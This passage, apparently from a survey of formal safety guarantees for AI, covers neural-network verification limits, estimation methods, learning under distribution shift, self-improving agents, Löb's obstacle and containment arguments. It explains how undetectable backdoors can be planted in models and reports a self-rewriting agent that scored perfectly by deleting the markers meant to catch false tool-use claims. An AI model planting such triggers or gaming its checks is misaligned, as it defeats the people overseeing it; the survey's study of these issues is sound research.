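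Researchers who want to read a language model's internal workings often train a simpler stand-in network whose features have labels such as "pathogen". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far the stand-in can differ from GPT-2 when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. Special training made those limits about 90% smaller, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

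They treated each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The models in their experiments had at most about two billion weights, a small fraction of the number in a modern chatbot. Unstable predictions are another difficulty. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and no verifier, however fast, could prove the model stable in those cases.

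Checking every input is impossible. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10^4,814 possible full-length inputs.

### Why some networks defeat every known method

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can check a "yes" quickly, given the right evidence. Here the question is whether some input breaks the rule, and the evidence is that input. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

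The proof works by hiding a logic puzzle inside a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some variables can be true or false in a way that satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can then detect a broken condition:

    max(0, c − a − b)

This equals 1 if A and B are false and C is true, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 for every other combination. Two more units per variable catch inputs such as 0.5 that are neither true nor false:

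    max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

Between 0 and 1, this term is zero only at the two ends. The network adds up all these terms, so its output can reach zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output stays above zero would therefore also solve every puzzle quickly. The competition uses 100 networks built in a similar way, from puzzles with known answers, to catch faulty verifiers.

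If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can verify all such networks in polynomial time. A second conjecture, that NP differs from coNP, limits how much AI could help by finding proofs for people to check. A single input that breaks the rule is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but if the conjecture is true, some safe networks have only enormously long proofs of safety, whatever proof system is used, and even a more capable AI could not shorten them.

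A particular network need not be hard to verify. The theorem is about the worst case, and people can train networks to be far from it, as the competition shows.

### The refuted hypothesis

Researchers often wanted to say more than "not quickly", and for that they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. Every added variable would then multiply the work by at least some constant factor. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, with separate algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time, where c is a constant:

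    2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

For large enough n, the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false. But the exponent shrinks relative to n extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates when Anthropic's method would overtake the best older ones. With Majdoddin's improvements, and for a favourable type of puzzle, this would happen at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For puzzles in general, it would happen at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's method tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Neither method will make verifiers run faster.

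The theory changes more, but less than one might expect. An argument that network verification must take exponential time can no longer rest on the premise that 3-SAT does. Brunner and colleagues show that most such arguments still work if they start from a weaker conjecture from 1990, which allows the exponent to be slightly smaller than n but not as small as n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. With a million variables, n^0.99 is still about 871,000, so the practical conclusion is the same. This weaker limit also applies to network verification, because the network that encodes a puzzle grows only in proportion to the puzzle. P versus NP remains open, and verification is still NP-complete.

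It isn't clear that the new 3-SAT speedup applies to network verification, even in theory. Using a 3-SAT algorithm on another problem requires translating that problem into 3-SAT, which can add variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples where a natural translation multiplies the number of variables by log n, which cancels the whole speedup. Translating a neural network also adds variables, because its arithmetic has to be written out in binary.

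### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

General-purpose verifiers can check a network without an explanation of how it works. A person who understands the network may be able to write a much shorter proof, just as a proof about ordinary code is shorter when it uses the programmer's reasons for believing the code is correct.

Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick the largest number from a short list. They used 151 random starting points and four list lengths, and devised 102 ways to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy.

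The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. This proof gives the model's exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses the model's method of giving most attention to the largest number and then copying it. The prover measures how much more attention the model gives to larger numbers, assumes that the rest of the weights interfere as much as they could, and shows that the model still usually outputs the largest number.

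Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees of the model's accuracy, but a better understanding of the model gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length. The obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that followed no pattern anyone could describe. Their effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. If this seriously weakens the guarantee for a network with one layer, it will weaken it much more for one with a hundred layers, unless researchers find structure in what now looks like noise.

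### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would give up certainty here. It proposes to assume that the irregularities don't line up if no one knows a reason they should, and to revise that assumption when someone finds one. This gives an estimate rather than a bound. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with whole numbers below 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

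Suppose we check 100 numbers and 60 score +1. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and puts the average at 0.2. ARC's kind of estimate starts from the assumption that the scores behave like unrelated coin flips. The 100 known scores then tell us nothing about the others, so they contribute only their own total:

    (60 − 40) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000002

The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is far better here. It could have been far worse if the scores had followed a hidden pattern. ARC makes the bold conjecture that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a pattern to discover, and that one can then use the pattern to revise the estimate.

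Estimates from the weights could be useful for safety because they might reveal how likely a disaster is even if it has never happened in a test, when sampling can't reveal much. For the pump's two-unit network, if all readings from 0 to 20 are equally likely, h₁ averages 10 and h₂ averages 2.5, so the average dose is 7.5. We can calculate this without running the network. For deeper networks, ARC carries averages and other statistical summaries from one layer to the next. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes the conjecture behind this work, that a method using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

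ARC now has an algorithm that estimates a network's average output better than sampling does, when the results are averaged over networks with random weights. This is promising mathematics, but it is still some way from a safety tool. Trained weights are not random, so the next step is to turn knowledge of a trained network's structure into better estimates. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also still needs to define the catastrophe whose probability it wants to estimate, which is the same problem that a safety specification poses.

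### Flaws that nobody can find

All this assumes that careful study of the weights will reveal what matters. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that it may not. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a network that approves loans. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets him get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

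Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The altered network treats one part of the application as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the contractor chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. For anyone without the key, finding an application that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal it. An inspector who reads the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

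For certain simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues removed that clue as well. These methods begin by drawing a large set of weights at random. The contractor instead draws them from a distribution that looks random but secretly favours one direction, and then trains the network honestly. Even someone with all the weights and the training data could not tell his network from a clean one without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

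A sound verifier would never certify the bad network as safe, because its bounds also cover the triggering inputs. If it could quickly certify the clean networks, it could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out if the cryptographers are right. So it must usually fail on both, and the bank learns nothing from the failure. As HAWK showed, cryptographers are sometimes wrong about what is hard, but it would be odd to rest the safety of AI on the hope that they are wrong here.

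The full-strength result covers only those simple methods, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such flaws by accident. The bank can also defend itself without finding the backdoor. It can train the network itself, or it can add noise to each application and take a vote, as in randomised smoothing, which may stop a sufficiently small trigger from working. ARC concludes that people should watch training as it happens and record each new structure as it appears, because a finished network's workings could be hidden from any inspector. Tegmark's plan to run verified code instead of the network would also avoid the problem.

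### What happens after the output

Nearly all the proofs above concern only the numbers that go into a network and come out of it. The aircraft proofs show that certain readings lead to certain advice, but whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, the wind and what the other pilot does.

Engineers can include some of this for small control systems. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition combines a network with equations for the machine it controls, and requires a proof that the machine, started from any state in a safe region, never leaves that region. Each state consists of two to six numbers. Nobody has equations like these for a chatbot's readers. The proofs about GPT-2 show that part of the model keeps attending to the same word. They don't cover its answers, which could still be either helpful or fraudulent.

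## Guarantees for systems that keep learning or rewrite themselves

Proofs about a trained network begin after training, when the weights are fixed. If a system keeps learning while people use it, its weights keep changing, and a proof about the earlier weights soon no longer applies. A system that rewrites its own code could replace the part that someone had verified. A lasting guarantee for such systems has to cover the method of learning or rewriting, whatever that method produces.

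### The classic guarantee for learners

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out what it would take to guarantee that a machine has learned something. Suppose a learner has a finite set of possible rules, H, and picks one that gives the right answer on all of its m training examples. The worry is that it picked a bad rule that got lucky. If a rule is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it gets m examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The learner had up to |H| bad rules to be fooled by, so:

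    chance that some bad rule fits every example  ≤  |H| × e^(−εm)
    to keep this chance below δ:   m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the chosen rule is *probably* (with a chance of at least 1 − δ) *approximately* correct (wrong in at most a fraction ε of future cases). Computer scientists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

Say the hospital pump has to learn one of 2²⁰ dosing rules, about a million, and its makers want 95% confidence that it errs in at most 1% of cases:

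    m = (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01 ≈ 1,686 examples

If there were only one rule, 300 examples would be enough, by the same 3/n calculation used for a drug trial. The other 1,386 are needed because there were a million chances to find a rule that fits by luck.

The bound requires many more examples for a large neural network. With 100 billion weights of 16 binary digits each, ln |H| is about 1.1 trillion, and the formula gives 110 trillion examples. Networks usually learn well from far fewer, so the bound is correct but of little use to anyone who trains them.

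### When the cases change

The calculation assumes that the training examples and the future cases come independently from the same source. Suppose one patient in 200 at the training hospital was a child, and the pump learned a rule that is right for every adult and wrong for every child. It is wrong in 0.5% of cases there, which is within its 1% guarantee. At a children's hospital, the same pump would be wrong about every patient.

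Researchers call this distribution shift. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as before, the error rate can't exceed kε, so a mild shift does limited damage. But at the children's hospital, children are 200 times as common, which raises the bound to 200% and so guarantees nothing. If a kind of case never came up in training, no value of k is large enough, and the bound doesn't apply.

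A system that keeps learning can also cause the shift itself. If a bank's program turns down an applicant, the bank never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. The program's later training data then come only from people it approved, and its predictions about the others can stay wrong for years.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

One remedy is to let the system learn from its mistakes in the new conditions. Theorists measure how well this works by the learner's *regret*, the reward it misses by not having followed a better policy from the start. Many algorithms guarantee that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, but they do so by trying more or less everything, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

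*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward for ever (Heaven) and the other to low reward for ever (Hell), and the agent can't tell which is which. If it picks the first action with probability p, it goes to Hell with probability 1 − p if the first action is right, and with probability p if the second is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. More intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. If the agent could also do nothing, it could stay out of Hell, but it would never learn which action leads to Heaven.

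Most of the theory avoids the problem of permanent mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or is regularly reset to its starting point. Some researchers instead compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent performs perfectly once a mistake has left it with only equally bad actions.

### Asking a mentor

People learn which mushrooms are poisonous by asking someone, not by eating them all. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can also ask for help. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the chances from every round. As the number of rounds grows, the agent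 should become almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of rounds in which it asks should fall to zero.

In general this is impossible, even if similar situations always carry similar risks. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest. Take a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. In a typical version of the construction, a wrong guess has an average risk of only one in 40,000:

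    wrong guesses:                     1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 450,000
    chance of surviving all of them:   (1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.00001

The mentor would have survived for certain.

The agent can succeed if two more things are true of the mentor. Plaut and his co-authors call the first local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to put the two spots far apart.

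The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy to match every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The VC dimension must be finite, and there must be a limit, like the k above, on how much situations crowd together. A stricter measure of simplicity makes that limit unnecessary. The 10,000 sections don't meet the simplicity condition, because any combination of safe actions is possible and the number of sections can grow without end.

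Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. It gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces the weight whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor. Before taking an action, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action, and if that situation is too different from the current one, it queries the mentor. Mistakes become rare as the algorithm learns, and each one is small because it queries the mentor in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues proved that the total extra risk, not just the average per round, goes to zero as T grows.

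The 2025 sequel extends the result from survival to reward. The agent never starts again, may never see the same situation twice, and still earns almost as much per round as the mentor would. This covers Heaven or Hell, where the agent simply asks. The cost is the number of questions, which grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors:

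| Numbers that describe a situation | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds before the agent asks only 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

So the agent does become self-sufficient, but for anything as complicated as driving, this would take longer than the universe is likely to last. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent examples at the start so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation. The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and doing this reliably is a major open problem.

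The theorems only compare the agent with its mentor, which is another limitation for AI that surpasses people. A surgeon can teach a robot to operate about as safely as she does. But if an AI proposes to release a new microbe that nobody understands, a human mentor may have no idea what is safe, and then being nearly as safe as the mentor doesn't make the agent safe. The 2024 paper suggests that where no reliable mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better not to use AI.

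### Believing the worst plausible theory

A machine that has nobody to ask could still be cautious about what it doesn't know. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares such a machine to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. That member may lose a vote, but if the committee always acts on the highest risk any member predicts, the true risk can't be higher than that prediction.

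Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the machine uses Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of theories that predicted the evidence well. Imagine three theories about a new painkiller:

| Theory | Probability, given the evidence | Chance that the proposed dose does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average risk is 1.4%. To get a guarantee, the machine ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05 it keeps A and B, and the worst-case risk among them is 5%. Lowering α to 0.004 adds C, which raises the worst-case risk to 90%.

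The designers can't choose whichever α gives the answer they like. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst case is at least as high as the true risk at every moment. This holds because misleading evidence has at most a δ chance of ever pushing the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value. If the true theory started at 10% and the designers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.005. Theory C then counts, and the machine refuses the dose.

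This theorem holds even when future cases differ from past ones, because a theory can predict how they will change. But the true theory must be on the list. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's starting probability by a measure of how well it fits the evidence, so a theory that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the real danger is that the painkiller reacts with grapefruit juice, and no theory on the list includes that reaction, they may all predict that the dose is safe.

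Listing every conceivable theory creates the opposite problem. If the list starts with a million equally likely theories, α must be below one in 20 million, so a theory that almost nobody would take seriously can be enough to block nearly anything.

The researchers saw this in an experiment with a simulated gambling machine that had ten levers and exploded if a payout was too high, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. With a very small α, the safeguard blocked almost every lever, and the player rarely died but won little. With α close to 1, it blocked few levers and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged the theories. Even a safeguard that uses the true risks can fail if its limit is too loose. If it allows a 10% risk at each of 25 pulls, the player could have a 93% chance of dying.

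The approach does offer an answer to tampering. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" make identical predictions until the sensors fail, so earlier evidence cannot separate them. A machine that averages the theories might settle on the wrong one, but a cautious machine keeps both. If the true theory counts interference with the sensors as harm, the cautious machine has grounds to block even the first attempt.

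Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had earlier applied the same kind of caution to an agent's own plans, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent is a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power. It chooses the plan that does best in the worst of its plausible models of the world, and lets a mentor act when it expects him to do better. If the true model is among those it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before, including kinds its designers didn't think to forbid.

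Computing power is also the practical obstacle for Bengio and his co-authors, because nobody has enough to calculate exact probabilities for a rich set of theories. They would instead train a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and they acknowledge that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is now trying to turn this into a working system. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* It is developing "Scientist AI", which is supposed to predict what will happen without wanting anything to happen. Other AI systems could then run their proposed actions past it. The formal case for its safety came out in July 2026, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested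 AI Predictor*, set out a design with three main features:

- The training data separate facts from claims. "The company wrote that the drug is safe" is a fact about the company. Whether the drug is safe is another statement, and the system has to work out its probability. It therefore learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
- Training never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Each training run works from a fixed set of data, and new observations have to wait for the next run.
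- A separate program asks the predictor how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with this last check in place:

    chance of a dangerous predictor  ≤  C × R

Suppose we group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. Before training, some fraction of each group is dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

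This inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a real disaster would take many false reassurances that are consistent with each other, and random errors seldom are. They argue that C is modest because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives a numerical estimate. Nobody can measure R by sampling untrained networks, since hardly any of them predict well enough to belong in the relevant groups. C could be large if something that makes a network good at predicting, such as skill at planning, also tends to make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen by accident but argue that it is unlikely.

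The theorem also measures harm by the probabilities that the training data support, which may be wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover a hazard if the data give no hint of it, as in the example of the missing theory about grapefruit juice. The paper excludes misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor. It lists requirements for separating facts from claims but has no finished method.

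In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio described the approach as getting safety by building in honesty. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right about the predictor, but there could still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a safeguard that acts on every plausible hazard will block many harmless requests. LawZero calls its case a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and it has proposed experiments to test them. It is also working on the agents that the theorem doesn't cover.

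### A machine that rewrites itself only with proof

A learning system changes its weights using an algorithm that its programmers wrote. A system that could also change the algorithm might improve much faster, but it might also damage itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design called a Gödel machine, which could change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

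It runs two programs side by side. One does the machine's ordinary work. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what it knows of its surroundings, and a utility function that measures success. The search is for a theorem of this form:

    switching to the new code now gives a higher expected utility
    than keeping the old code and continuing the search

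The machine doesn't adopt the first small improvement it finds if it would do better to wait, since the old code might find a better change later. Once it has a proof that switching now is better than waiting, it switches. The new code can replace everything, including the program that searches for proofs.

The machine judges every change to itself by its existing utility function, so it won't swap its goal for an easier one. This protects the goal but not the people around the machine. If someone built Wiener's bottle factory this way, it would get provably better at making bottles, even if they buried its owner.

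Some improvements are easy to prove, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It is harder to prove that a new image-recognition network would be better than the machine's current one, because that depends on what the cameras will see, and the axioms can only assume probabilities for that. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. A machine that requires proof will also reject many good changes because it can't find proofs for them, and computability theory shows that no procedure could decide for every self-modifying program whether it will stay safe. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of Schmidhuber's idea could not be built until there were agents based on language models, and those don't use proofs.

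### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

There is a stranger difficulty when the new code will act on proofs of its own. Imagine an agent that does something only if it can prove, from its axioms, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same policy, and it would like to argue as follows:

1. My successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
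2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. So everything it does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second line. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) writes this in symbols, where ⊢ means "proves":

    if   Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X)   then   Σ ⊢ X

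The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much like Gödel's. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then X", and suppose the system can prove "if X is provable, then X".

1. If L is provable, the system can prove L, and it can also prove *that L is provable*. Put together, these give X. So if L is provable, X is provable.
2. The system can go through that reasoning itself. Using our supposition, it concludes: if L is provable, then X.
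3. That conclusion is L, so the system has just proved L.
4. By the first step, it can therefore prove X.

If the agent could prove that a successor using the same reasoning is always right when it proves an action safe, it could prove the statement "if filling the drip with bleach is provably safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that filling the drip with bleach is safe. The same argument applies to every other action, so the agent would end up approving anything.

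Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can avoid this obstacle once by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms, so agents that are meant to improve get worse at reasoning with each generation.

The agent could avoid the problem only if it could foresee and check all of its successor's actions, in which case it would hardly need a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine which merely edits its own code has the same problem, because it can't even confirm that its reasoning before the edit was sound.

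Several partial solutions exist. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power, though they considered the puzzle only partly resolved. Designers could also forbid the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two that don't. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI replaced certainty with probabilities. Their ideal reasoner can come to trust its own future judgments, but the theorem holds only in the limit, as its reasoning time grows without bound.

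The obstacle is a real problem for anyone who wants a chain of proofs from the first machine to its most distant descendant, but less of one for people who will accept good evidence. Mathematicians trust arithmetic although arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and this trust doesn't lead them to accept every claim. A machine could likewise rely on its axioms without a proof that they are sound, but then it wouldn't have a complete proof that its successor can be trusted.

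### Tests instead of proofs

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber's design does, but tests each change instead of proving that it helps. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive and has that agent rewrite its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. It then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Mediocre versions stay in the archive too, because later versions descended from them may perform much better.

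The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The gains came entirely from code that the agents wrote for themselves, though today's models do much better without help.

Tests are easier to satisfy than proofs, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In one experiment, the developers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the developers relied on to detect false claims. Requiring proofs wouldn't have helped, because a Gödel machine could do the same if its utility function were the score. The developers noticed because they kept a record of every change and read it.

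Choosing the best of many versions also weakens the evidence from a test, for the same reason that a PAC learner needs more examples when it has more rules to choose from. For scores on independent tasks, a standard bound on the gap between the measured and the true success rate is:

    margin = √( (ln(number of agents) + ln(2/δ)) / (2 × number of tasks) )

With 200 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for one agent and 14 for the best of 80. Even the 14-point margin is too small, because each agent's code depends on how its ancestors scored. Strictly, the calculation should count every agent the process might have written, not just the 80 it wrote. A jump from 20% to 50% is still too big to be luck, but 200 tasks are too few to detect a rewrite that makes a rare disaster slightly more likely.

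Later systems leave less of the design fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools in the middle of a job. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change the program that kept the archive and chose the parents. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions, even the procedure for making modifications can be modified. Anyone who wants a statistical guarantee from such a system has to keep at least the tests where the agents can't rewrite them.

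## Whether computability theory rules such proofs out

The guarantees described so far rest on assumptions that may fail, or need more computing power than anyone has. Some researchers go further and argue that theorems about the limits of computers, beginning with one Turing published in 1936, rule out proofs of safety for any sufficiently capable AI.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

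Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Nobody has proved it, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Now consider this program:

    for n = 4, 6, 8, …:
        if n is not the sum of two primes, wipe the disk

Anyone who reads code can see what the program does, but it is safe only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, tested a program of this kind for a million steps. It checked every even number up to about two million without doing anything forbidden. A second program, built on the false claim that every square is below a million, broke the rule at step 1,001. The test can therefore catch violations, but it can't show whether a program will break the rule after the test ends.

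This is only one program, and somebody may yet prove the conjecture, but Turing's theorem is about a method that would work for every program. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a checker always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops for ever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every input.

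In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the unsolvability of the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose we want to know whether some program M ever stops. We write a new program that runs M, with M cut off from the outside world, and then wipes the disk. The new program wipes the disk exactly when M stops, so a perfect detector of disk-wiping programs would also solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not for properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

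### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. Their example is a program that runs an arbitrary second program and then, if the second one stops, harms people. A procedure that could always determine whether a program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as input. They conclude that no procedure can stop a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act.

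The theorem is correct, but the paper's title overstates it. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, so by the same argument a laptop could not be contained either. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use billions of programs with practical confidence, but no proof, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how capable the machine would be, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

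The public version went further still. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* has an alarming title, but its text says that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers, the "every" and the "some":

    ruled out:   some checker judges every program correctly
    needed:      some useful program has a proof that it is safe

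*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can likewise choose to build a program they know how to verify. The response adds that they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

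Even that restriction may be unnecessary. Suppose the hospital pump calculates a dose by running any program that a superintelligence sends it, in a sealed part of its memory, and then delivers either the result or 10 milligrams, whichever is smaller. Nobody has a method for predicting what every such program will do, or whether it will finish. The pump still never delivers more than 10 milligrams at a time, which can be proved in one line. If the program runs forever, the patient gets no painkiller, which is a failure but doesn't break the limit.

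Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, which couldn't help with problems like epidemics or poverty. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't follow from undecidability, as their own example of the "busy beaver" shows. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. Three years later an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof checked by the proof assistant Coq. The undecidability of the general problem didn't prevent a proof for five states, though larger sizes will need new ideas.

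### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that people can neither verify nor control advanced AI. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he starts by arguing that we trust a proof only as far as we trust its checker, so the checker needs a second checker, which needs a third, and so on. More checking can bring our confidence closer to 100%, but can't get it there.

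He is right, as the bugs in Lean's kernel showed. But the regress applies equally to arithmetic and to his own paper, which he says is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". If a high probability is good enough for his argument, we have to ask how high it must be for AI, and we can't work that out from the regress.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, answers that when extinction is possible, there is no such thing as partial safety. He also argues that control and safety conflict. His example is a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop:

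- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
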